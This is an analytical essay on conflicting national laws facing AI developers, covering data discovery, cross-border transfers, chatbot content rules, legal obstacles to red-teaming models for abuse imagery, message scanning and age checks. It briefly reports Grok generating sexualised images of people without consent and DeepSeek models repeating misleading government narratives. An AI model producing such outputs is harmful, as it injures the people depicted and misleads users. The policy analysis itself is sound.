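Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval. Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's New Data Security Law in U.S. Discovery Disputes* puts the maximum fine at 5 million yuan, about $740,000, and adds that authorities can suspend the business in serious cases. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information.

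A company can obey both countries only if it obtains approval, which it cannot grant itself. The generic drug makers in *PLIVA* also needed an agency's help, and the Supreme Court held that this made it impossible for them to comply with both laws. American courts have been less willing to accept that argument when the conflict is with Chinese law.

Several courts avoided the conflict by reading the law narrowly. In *Valsartan* (2021), a lawsuit over contaminated blood pressure drugs, the court reasoned that China's Data Security Law only bars giving data to courts, whereas American litigants give documents to each other. A court in Illinois adopted the same reading in 2022. The law's wording supports this reading, but as the Transnational Litigation Blog points out, the conflict returns once somebody files the documents in court.

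US judges have read the Personal Information Protection Law just as narrowly. It lets companies process data without consent to fulfil "statutory duties or obligations". In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a software dispute, a judge held that these include duties under foreign law, such as complying with discovery orders. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* reports that another court followed this reading in 2023. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations excludes foreign orders. The American reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 41, which would achieve little if any foreign court order could override it. But Winston & Strawn's *When US Discovery Meets China's New Data and Privacy Laws* points out that neither party in *Cadence* relied on that article.

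The judge in *Valsartan* also suggested that Chinese companies unhappy with American discovery could stop doing business in the United States. In *Bartlett*, the Supreme Court had refused to treat leaving the market as a way out of a conflict between state and federal law, but no rule requires courts to take the same approach to conflicts with foreign law.

In more recent decisions, courts have taken Chinese law more seriously. Investors who sued the ride-hailing company DiDi asked about official inquiries made into its data security before it sold shares in New York. HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*, an article by a company that sells discovery services, reports that the court thought Chinese law probably forbade an answer but ordered one because the information was so important, and that it refused some of the investors' other requests. Courts can also soften an order, for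 example by restricting who sees the documents or making the party that wants them pay for the legal checks.

### Laws that create a conflict on purpose

Most of the conflicts in earlier sections arose by accident, but a blocking statute creates one deliberately by forbidding people to comply with certain foreign orders. The law firm Baker Botts notes that some of these laws, including the French one in *Aérospatiale*, are aimed directly at American discovery.

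When a French statute makes it a crime for a company to hand over documents to an American court, the company can truthfully give the judge that reason for refusing. Without the statute, it would have no excuse. The French legislature wants the judge to send the request through the treaty instead, so that French authorities control what leaves the country. The company can then obey both laws. If the judge does not use the treaty, the company faces a strict conflict, which the legislature made possible in order to put pressure on a foreign court.

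The threat of foreign punishment has to be believable. American judges have noticed that France has rarely enforced its statute, and they apply the same reasoning to other laws. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Court Rejects Chinese Data Privacy Law* reports that one judge doubted the defendants faced serious penalties in China because they could name nobody punished there for obeying an American discovery request. Sant objects that this reasoning gives foreign governments a reason to punish companies that had no good choice. It also rewards the countries that least respect American court orders.

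Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign Data Protection Laws* argues that data protection laws deserve more weight than blocking statutes because they protect something other than the country's own litigants. China fined DiDi $1.2 billion under its data laws, which suggests that it takes them seriously at home. The argument is good for the general rules on privacy and security but weaker for provisions such as Article 36, which applies only when foreign authorities want the data.

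A blocking statute can also allow exceptions. The EU's 1996 statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but the Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would cause serious damage.

### The CLOUD Act against Article 48

In 2013 American criminal investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't cover data stored abroad. While the case was before the Supreme Court, the US Congress settled the question by passing the *CLOUD Act* (2018), which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Act covers companies that host AI systems in the cloud, and probably companies that run chatbots.

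The Act includes a procedure for conflicts:

1. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change the demand. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a resident of the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government.
2. The provider must preserve the data, but usually need not hand it over while the court decides.
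3. The court can cancel or change the demand only if disclosure really would break that law, the customer really is a foreigner living abroad, and the interests of justice require it.
4. To judge the interests of justice, the court weighs factors such as both countries' interests, the likely penalties, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data in a less harmful way.

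A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and offers providers similar chances to object. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, according to Lawfare. The EU has none, although conflicts with its GDPR matter most to American AI companies in Europe. A provider that fears breaking the GDPR therefore has to rely on the older, judge-made comity rules, which the Act preserves.

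Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data still apply. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that a company in the EU therefore needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a ground for sending it abroad, and that the foreign order itself is neither. If a treaty provides for cooperation between governments, the company should normally refer the foreign authority to the treaty process.

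Article 48 is not an absolute ban. A company might rely on its legitimate interests in exceptional circumstances, or on the exception for legal claims. But the EDPB interprets the transfer exceptions narrowly, as mainly covering occasional disclosures. It has also said that, on one set of facts involving foreign police, people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding punishment.

Which company receives the order also matters. Suppose the FBI wants a French user's chats from a server in Dublin. If it orders the Irish subsidiary to produce them, Article 48 applies. If it orders the American parent, which then asks the subsidiary for the data, the EDPB says Article 48 does not apply. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, though an EU decision approving transfers to the United States may provide that ground. Without a legal basis, the group faces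 a strict conflict whichever company receives the order.

US law can also conflict with European demands for data. Since 18 August 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) has let police and prosecutors in most EU countries demand electronic evidence directly from providers, including American ones. But the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers from disclosing the content of messages to foreign governments. Under Article 17 of the regulation, a provider can object that the order conflicts with foreign law, and a court then weighs the two countries' interests.

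DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a policy paper supported by Microsoft, describes a workshop where experts thought Article 17 would be of limited use. Like the CLOUD Act, it lists considerations without ranking them, and no court had yet applied it. American law could thus bar a provider from obeying a European order while European law bars it from obeying an American one.

### Moving data across borders

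Orders to hand over data are fairly rare, but a company that trains or runs one AI model for the whole world moves data constantly.

The GDPR lets personal data leave the EU freely if the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination protects data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise the company needs safeguards, such as a standard contract, or must qualify for a narrow exception. The current decision for the United States, from 2023, covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Court of Justice struck down the two earlier decisions in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

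The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, appealed to the Court of Justice. Tech Policy Press reported that a hearing was expected at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the FTC at will. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires that oversight to be independent. The campaign group noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the decision to be withdrawn. In a letter on behalf of the EDPB, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework.

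*Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (Propp and Swire, 2026) defends another part of the Data Privacy Framework, the American tribunal that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Supreme Court struck down a statute, whereas this tribunal was created by an executive order and a Justice Department regulation. The distinction is fair, but a president could revoke the order. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported in November that the officials responsible on both sides were confident the framework was not in danger, though the Court of Justice may disagree.

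If the framework no longer applied, companies would return to standard contracts, but those contracts don't bind American intelligence agencies. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on such contracts after the 2020 ruling. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate protection. Remote access counts as a transfer, so an engineer who reads chat logs from another country can break the rule without copying any files.

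The United States also restricts data exports. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 bans or restricts many deals that give China, Russia and four other countries, or companies tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. "Bulk" means, for example, genomic data on more than 100 people or health data on more than 10,000. Unlike the GDPR, the rule covers anonymized data. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot that can repeat the health records it was trained on. If an American subsidiary licenses that chatbot to its parent company in one of the six countries, it has illegally supplied the data.

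China's rules depend on how much data leaves the country. Under provisions from 2024, a company generally needs an official security assessment to export ordinary personal information on more than a million people in a year. For 100,000 to a million people, a standard contract or a certificate is enough, and exports covering fewer than 100,000 people are exempt. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information and to "important data", which the authorities define partly by its relevance to national security.

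| Data | To the United States | To the EU | To China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans' personal data | Allowed to companies in the framework | Already there | Needs safeguards that are hard to provide |
| Americans' bulk sensitive data | Already there | Allowed, with limits on resale | Largely banned or restricted |
| Chinese personal data | Depends on amount and type | Depends on amount and type | Already there |

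Two bans on moving data never conflict, because a company can obey both by leaving the data where it is. But the bans can prevent a single training run on data from both countries. The company might leave out one country's data, such as China's, or send a copy of the model to each country for further training. But the weights may memorise some of the data used there, so bringing them back can itself export data.

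A strict conflict arises only when one rule requires handing over data that another rule forbids moving. For example, China's intelligence law requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence agencies. If those agencies told a Chinese parent company to obtain Americans' health data from its subsidiary, the American rule could forbid the subsidiary to supply it. Preventing such access was one of the main reasons for the American rule.

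### What may a chatbot say?

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Services must not, for example, generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Under a 2024 technical standard for these services, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is meant to answer, so developers can't comply by making it refuse everything political.

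President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The models must put historical accuracy first and must not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Because the order restricts what agencies buy, a company that ignores it may lose the sale, but it breaks no law unless it has signed a contract promising to comply.

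Suppose a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters. No single answer would suit both governments, because an accurate answer would be risky in China, while a refusal or the Chinese government's account would be hard to defend to the other government as truth-seeking.

The company can comply with both rules by giving different answers to the public in China and to an American agency, as long as each rule allows at least one answer. China's measures restrict only the first answer, because they exempt services not offered to the public on the mainland. The executive order restricts only the second. The rules can conflict only if the company also decides to give the same answer to both, to save money or on principle, which neither government requires.

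Germany's criminal ban on Holocaust denial is unlikely to conflict with the American executive order, because an accurate model wouldn't deny the Holocaust anyway. The AI Act's duty to correct bias is more likely to cause friction, because American officials might regard the correction as ideological. The duty covers high-risk systems in Europe and the order covers models sold to American agencies, so a company may face both if it sells the same model in both places. It would still have some room to comply by disclosing its choices, because the order permits ideological judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user".

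A developer can easily give different answers in different countries when a filter or written instructions produce them, but this is harder when training has built the behaviour into the model's weights. In 2025 a US government evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. People outside China were getting answers shaped by Chinese rules that didn't apply to them.

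Content rules can strictly conflict if a country regulates what people see abroad. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that EU law does not prevent national courts from ordering a platform to remove illegal content worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a similar order in 2017, which required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. An American court later declared the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States. But American law permitted Google to show the websites and did not require it to, so Google could obey both countries by removing them. Under the narrow test, a strict conflict would arise only if another country required Google to show them.

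### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | Both countries lift their bans for certain orders | Needs political trust and covers few cases |
| Adequacy decision | One side permits transfers to the other | A court can strike it down |
| Blocking statute | One side adds a ban | The company may pay for the dispute |
| Local storage | The company keeps data in one country | A foreign parent may still control the data |

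Bilateral agreements are the only remedy in the table designed to remove the contradiction between an order and a ban. Each country removes the legal barriers that would stop a provider from complying with the other's qualifying orders, according to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*. Under the CLOUD Act, the US law that allows such agreements, a foreign order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be subject to independent review. It must not target Americans. An EU-US agreement could provide the international basis described in Article 48.

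Participants in the DFRLab workshop said the British agreement was valuable and heavily used, but that its limits on investigating the other country's nationals had caused more trouble than expected. They said the EU-US talks had stalled for political reasons. Even if the talks succeed, the resulting agreement would address serious crime, so it would not help with civil lawsuits such as the one in which OpenAI had to keep deleted chats.

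An adequacy decision is broader because it covers routine transfers of business data. But it only removes an obstacle to moving the data and doesn't require anyone to disclose it. A company that complies with a foreign disclosure order still needs a legal basis for doing so.

Local storage is the remedy companies can adopt by themselves, and it helps with export bans. It does little against the CLOUD Act, which covers data a provider controls wherever that data is stored. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* points out that customers can put data beyond the exclusive reach of American law by changing who manages it. In 2015, for example, Microsoft announced a German cloud service in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data. The service stopped accepting new customers three years later.

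Encryption can also take control of data away from a provider if only the customer holds the key. This works well for stored files, but a chatbot normally has to read a question to answer it. An AI developer can go further by licensing its model to an independent local company that runs it on its own computers and keeps the logs. The developer then has no chats to hand over, but it also can't use them to improve the model or check how people use it.

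## Can a safety duty require what criminal or privacy law forbids?

Moving a model to another country doesn't help when one country's own laws conflict. A government may want AI companies to protect children, for example, while its criminal or privacy law forbids the most direct way of doing so. Such conflicts have arisen over tests for illegal images, scans of private messages and checks on the age of chatbot users.

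### Testing for images that are a crime to make

Governments expect developers to ensure that their models cannot produce child sexual abuse material. A developer can test this by trying to make the model produce some, but if the safeguards fail, the tester may have committed a crime. British law bans making or possessing such images even when they are entirely artificial.

Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. They therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

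"Significant legal risk" is probably more accurate. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defence for someone who needs to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that its tests prevent crime, but only at its own trial, and it is unclear whether a court would accept routine product testing as crime prevention.

Whether the two laws strictly conflict depends on what the safety rule requires. If it requires only reasonable safeguards, a developer can comply with both laws by installing safeguards without fully testing them. The laws are still in tension, because untested safeguards protect children much less. A rule that required the tests would strictly conflict with the criminal law, but neither Britain nor the United States appears to have such a rule.

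While this conflict lasts, developers that test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material put their staff at risk of prosecution, but skipping the tests leaves people at risk of having their images abused. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to a UK government factsheet (2026). The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Better testing would prevent only some of this abuse, because many offenders use open models they have adapted themselves.

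### Britain's authorised testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets a minister create a defence for people the minister has authorised to test technology. These testers may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, or whether a tool could be used that way.

The Act does not say what kinds of people or organisations can apply. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it had technology firms and child safety charities in mind, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says the minister could also authorise officials.

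The Act leaves the conditions to later regulations, which may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation;
- let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it;
- make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine;
- charge testers for the cost of the scheme.

According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the government also promised to set up a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers, who could find the work distressing.

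The minister has had the power to make these regulations since 29 June 2026, but the defence will not exist until the minister uses it and both Houses of Parliament approve the draft. As of early December, the government does not appear to have made any. A company that tests its model today therefore has no more protection than it had before the Act.

Even then, the defence will cover only the British offences listed in the Act. An authorised tester in London who sent the results to a colleague in California could still break American law. Testing will also remain voluntary, although the children's charity NSPCC wanted the government to make it compulsory. Compulsory testing would be reasonable once the defence exists, but would create a strict conflict before then.

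### American proposals for a safe harbour

In the United States, a tester may not know whether an image is illegal even after making it. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic images that involved no real child, though obscene images can still be illegal. Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. A developer cannot know in advance whether its model will produce protected or unprotected images. State laws add to the risk, and OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material by August 2025.

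Fear of prosecution has held back testing at the main American developers. They rely more on refusing prohibited requests, watching for repeated attempts and reporting suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. These measures are useful, but a company that cannot test them fully may learn of a gap only when a user finds it. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok after its image generator made sexualised pictures of people without their consent. Some countries had banned the chatbot, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page.

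Stanford researchers had already recommended that Congress create a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies that test responsibly, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. After the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings. Newser reports that she drew a comparison with computer security, where the Justice Department did not announce protection for good-faith researchers until 2022, after major Russian hacks.

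OpenAI wants states to protect good-faith safety research and "red-teaming" (trying to make a model misbehave in order to fix it). It also wants federal protection for tests that involve images. It needs both because a state cannot stop a federal prosecution, and federal protection doesn't bind state prosecutors unless Congress overrides state law.

| | British defence | Good-faith safe harbour, as OpenAI proposes | Justice Department policy, as for hacking |
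|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | People a minister has authorised | Anyone who tests in good faith | Anyone prosecutors consider to be acting in good faith |
| When the tester can be sure of it | Before the test | Possibly only after a court agrees | Possibly only after prosecutors decide |
| Main gap | Foreign law | The other level of government | State law, and a later change of policy |

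The British model gives testers more certainty, but the government decides who may test and could be slow or selective in approving testers. A good-faith rule would let a small research group start testing immediately, but an offender could claim to be a researcher. OpenAI accepts that the protection should not cover negligent or reckless conduct.

Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. That is a fair warning, because a safe harbour removes an excuse for not testing but does not give anyone a reason to test.

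Congress is considering narrower measures. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would protect companies that store abuse material for the police. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, according to Congress Docket's page on the bill. A bill backed by Senator Cornyn deals with abuse images that developers unintentionally collect in training data. Neither bill would obviously protect a tester, because testing a finished model is different from storing evidence or cleaning data.

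### When the EU's permission to scan messages ran out

Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has protected the confidentiality of messages sent through apps and webmail. Providers may not monitor these messages without the consent of the users concerned unless a law allows it. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let providers voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse. Some scanning tools compare images with known abuse images, and others use AI to recognise new abuse images or attempts to groom a child.

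The derogation, which the EU had already extended once, was due to end on 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed another extension in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. But the European Parliament rejected it, and RTP's *Plataformas digitais deixam de poder detetar conteúdos de pornografia infantil* (2026) reported that platforms could no longer voluntarily search for child sexual abuse material from 3 April.

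Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament had objected to scanning without judicial review. Parliament later dropped that objection and asked only for an exclusion for end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. On 9 July it voted for an exclusion covering messages that are, have been or will be end-to-end encrypted (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse online*, 2026).

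The member states accepted this on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The new derogation lasts until 3 April 2028, while negotiations continue on a permanent law (CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) describes WhatsApp and Signal as exempt. Because the derogation is a permission to monitor, being exempt from it means that the ban on monitoring still fully applies to their encrypted messages.

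Providers therefore had no specific legal basis for scanning for about sixteen weeks. It is unclear which of them stopped. The EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament and a supporter of the derogation, put the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*. That rate, equal to 20 million a year, looks much too high for Europe alone, because according to Pfefferkorn the whole American reporting system, which takes reports from around the world, received just over 30 million in 2024. During a similar gap in early 2021, Facebook stopped scanning European messages, while Google and Microsoft said they would continue.

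This was not a strict conflict, because no EU law required providers to scan private messages, and US law requires them only to report abuse they find, not to look for it. A provider could therefore obey every law by not scanning, but child abuse that scanning would have found could then continue. If it kept scanning, it risked enforcement, and its users lost confidentiality that the law guaranteed them.

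The directive protects communication between people, so it probably doesn't cover someone's conversation with a chatbot. An AI company that checks its users' prompts for abuse has to justify this under the GDPR instead.

Britain avoids part of the problem by limiting the duty. In November 2026 its online safety regulator, Ofcom, completed rules that would require large platforms to search for new abuse images as well as known ones, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom says it has no power to make companies scan people's devices.

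### Checking ages without collecting identities

A company that must treat children differently needs to know which of its users are children, but privacy laws require it to collect as little data as possible. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill introduced by Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, would impose both requirements. Chatbot providers would have to treat every user as a child until they had verified otherwise, and periodically estimate each account holder's age. They could collect only the data they needed for this, could not use it for anything else, and would have to delete it when they no longer needed it.

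The bill lets a provider hire another firm to estimate ages. It also forbids the provider to "share or sell" the data to any other entity, but this doesn't conflict with using a contractor, because the bill defines sharing as passing on data for targeted advertising.

Providers have three main methods:

| Method | What the chatbot company learns | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | A guess, based on a face or on behaviour | People near the age limit |
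| Identity check | Often a name, photo and exact birth date | Forged or borrowed documents |
| Proof of an age band | Only that the user is, say, over 18 | A borrowed phone or account |

Estimation is the least accurate method. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from faces. On visa photos, the best was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier. In early results from a 2025 Australian government trial, estimates were within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. Errors of that size matter most for people near an age limit, such as 17-year-olds.

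A provider can miss fewer children by setting a higher cut-off, but more adults then have to prove their age. Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 children, with these invented error rates:

| The system accepts anyone who seems to be at least | Children accepted as adults | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10,000 (10%) | 90,000 (10%) |
| 25 | 1,000 (1%) | 270,000 (30%) |

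The higher cut-off protects 9,000 more children but triples the number of adults who have to prove their age. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, if the system labelled someone a child, the provider could treat that person as an adult only if it had "actual knowledge" that they were 18. That will often require an identity document, so providers can still end up collecting many identity documents under a law that starts with age estimation.

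Identity checks are more accurate, but the documents are valuable to thieves. In 2025 the messaging platform Discord said hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from a company that handled its customer support. Discord held the photos to settle disputes about age.

With a proof of age, a bank or government agency that already knows someone's birth date puts a signed statement on their phone confirming that they are over 18. The chatbot company can verify the signature without learning the person's name or birth date. In the best designs, the issuer doesn't find out where the person uses the proof, and two websites can't tell that they have had the same visitor. The European Commission published a design for such an app in July 2025. The proof is based on a document, so it has no real equivalent to the error rates of face estimation. It can still fail when a child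 borrows a parent's phone, and it excludes adults who have no suitable document.

Regulators accept more than one method of checking age. Ofcom accepts facial age estimation and identity documents if they are "highly effective", but not a user's own statement of age. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors accept age estimation for moderate risks but expect firmer proof for services such as pornography. The EDPB advises against identifying users, which favours proofs of age over identity checks. The SAFE KIDS Act would let a company rely on a simple signal from a phone's operating system or app store that the user is over 18, unless the company has conflicting information.

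For most services, these demands are in tension but compatible, because a company can check ages while collecting little data. The closest thing to a strict conflict comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which generally requires a parent's consent before a service for children collects personal information from a child under 13. If such a service had to scan a face to learn a user's age, it could break this law before learning that the user was 12. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said it would not enforce the consent rule against companies that collect data solely to check age and meet certain conditions. That removes most of the risk, but state attorneys general can also enforce the law, so only Congress can end the conflict completely.

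A provider could avoid checking ages if the law let it give every user the protections meant for children. Adults would get a more restricted chatbot, but nobody would have to show a face or a passport. The SAFE KIDS Act starts from this position but rules it out by requiring age estimation. The Youth AI Privacy Act could make estimation harder. It would limit what chatbots remember about minors, and some systems estimate age from past conversations, according to *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online harm.

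### Do safety exceptions grow?

Critics of these measures fear that an exception made for child safety will spread. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called the member states' position on the permanent scanning law a "Trojan Horse" because it would make voluntary mass scanning permanent (Euronews (2025)). Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* explains how a law that permits scanning could also pressure platforms to do it. If the law treats scanning as a way to reduce risk, platforms may scan more to protect themselves from liability. Breyer also warned that the law could lead to age checks that restrict access to online services.

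The EU has already prolonged its derogation, and Britain has already widened its testing defence. The EU meant its 2021 derogation to last three years, but it now runs until 2028. The British government first proposed a testing power for tools that generate child abuse images, then extended it to extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and advice on grooming before Parliament passed it. The minister can add further offences with Parliament's approval. The British extension is easy to defend, because a developer testing for those other harms faces the same legal obstacle. Critics have a stronger case against the EU's repeated extensions, since each one makes scanning look more normal without settling whether it should be permanent.

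But the EU's derogation also became narrower in 2026, when Parliament excluded encrypted messages. Parliament could do this because the original derogation had an end date, so supporters of scanning needed a new law and had to accept Parliament's terms to get one. If the original had been permanent, opponents would have had to persuade the Commission to propose a change and the member states to accept it. But the expiry left scanning without a clear legal basis for sixteen weeks.

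Lawmakers offer other safeguards. The SAFE KIDS Act says that nothing in it requires a provider to weaken encryption. It also forbids providers to train AI on data they collect when a user seems to be at risk of suicide or other serious harm. Limits on data use are harder to enforce than a law's end date, because somebody has to inspect a company's systems to find out whether it has reused a child's face scan or a conversation about suicide.

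## What do developers do when one system cannot satisfy every rule?

Legislatures and courts took months or years to settle some of the conflicts described so far, and several remain unsettled. A developer with a launch date has to decide sooner. It can change the product, ask an authority for an answer, stay out of the market, or break one of the rules and accept the consequences.

### Building to the strictest rule

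The simplest plan is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. In May 2018 Microsoft promised customers worldwide the main rights that the GDPR gives Europeans, such as access to their data. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider pattern the "Brussels effect". Companies adopt EU rules globally when the EU market is too valuable to leave and separate versions would cost too much.

Following the stricter law works when the laws require different amounts of the same thing. If one law requires five days' notice and another ten, a company that always gives ten days' notice obeys both. Similarly, a company subject to two minimum retention periods can obey both by following the longer one.

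Applying the strictest rule everywhere fails when one law requires what another forbids, because neither is stricter in every respect. For example, a requirement to keep data for three years is stricter about evidence, while a requirement to delete it after one year is stricter about privacy. Adopting either as a global policy makes the problem worse, because the company then breaks the other law wherever it applies.

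### Regional versions

Developers can instead change the settings from place to place, as one does with a chatbot that answers differently in China. This works if the rules depend on where the user is and the company can find that out. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, requires notice to applicants who live in the city, but an applicant's internet address may only place them at an office in New Jersey. Regional versions also don't help with rules that apply to a company wherever its users are, such as the CLOUD Act. Each version also needs its own testing.

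### Designing the conflict away

A developer can sometimes design the system to avoid the conflict. For example, the developer has no chat to delete or hand over if a phone processes the request itself, and nobody has to redact names from a log that never contained them.

Some designs can help even when rules seem impossible to satisfy together. The bank in the first example had to log every loan decision, leave the log unaltered, and hold no personal data about a customer who objects. It could encrypt each customer's details with a separate key before writing them to the log, and store the keys elsewhere. When a customer objects, the bank destroys that customer's key. The log stays unchanged, so an auditor can confirm that nobody has tampered with it, but nobody can read the customer's name or income any more.

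Engineers call this crypto-shredding, but it may not legally count as erasure. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority wrote that destroying a key comes close to erasure in its effects but is not strictly the same thing. If someone forgets to destroy a backup of the key, the data can still be decrypted. Once every copy is gone, no one, including the auditor, can check whether the bank treated that customer fairly.

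### Asking for an answer first

If the law is unclear, a company can ask the regulator what it requires. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a formal procedure for this, called "specification proceedings". The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that the Commission has six months to set out binding measures and cannot fine the company in the same decision. The Commission opened two such proceedings on Apple's systems in September 2024. In January 2026 it opened one on how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses.

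The company may not like the answer. Apple went to the EU's General Court in 2025 to challenge the measures it received.

A provider can also test its system in a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act. If it follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaching the Act. Under Article 57, this protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for the other law also helped supervise the system and gave guidance. A provider with conflicting duties should therefore involve both authorities.

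Developers can also sue to block a rule, but this takes longer, and the rule usually stays in force in the meantime. xAI still has to comply with California's training data law while it appeals, though its suit against Colorado won a pause of that state's rule. Disclosure is easier than either option, but it only resolves conflicts with rules against deception, like the one the FTC wants to apply to altered outputs.

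### Why did Apple hold back Siri AI in Europe?

Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), which Apple published the same day, said that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads that year but would on Macs and Apple's headset.

The DMA requires Apple to give rivals access to the same iPhone features that its own services use. Apple says regulators have adopted an "extreme interpretation" of this duty that would force it to let any assistant read private data and control other apps from the day Siri AI launched, without essential protections. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let rival assistants use those features safely, and wanted 18 months to introduce it, but the Commission refused.

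The Commission denies that the law caused the delay. In its Q&A, it says that the DMA doesn't stop Apple from launching anything new in the EU and that Apple alone made the decision. It also says that rivals' access would depend on users' consent, and that Apple had offered no concrete plan that complied, only a request to be exempt for 18 months or more. In *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Chan (2026) quotes a spokesman who compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

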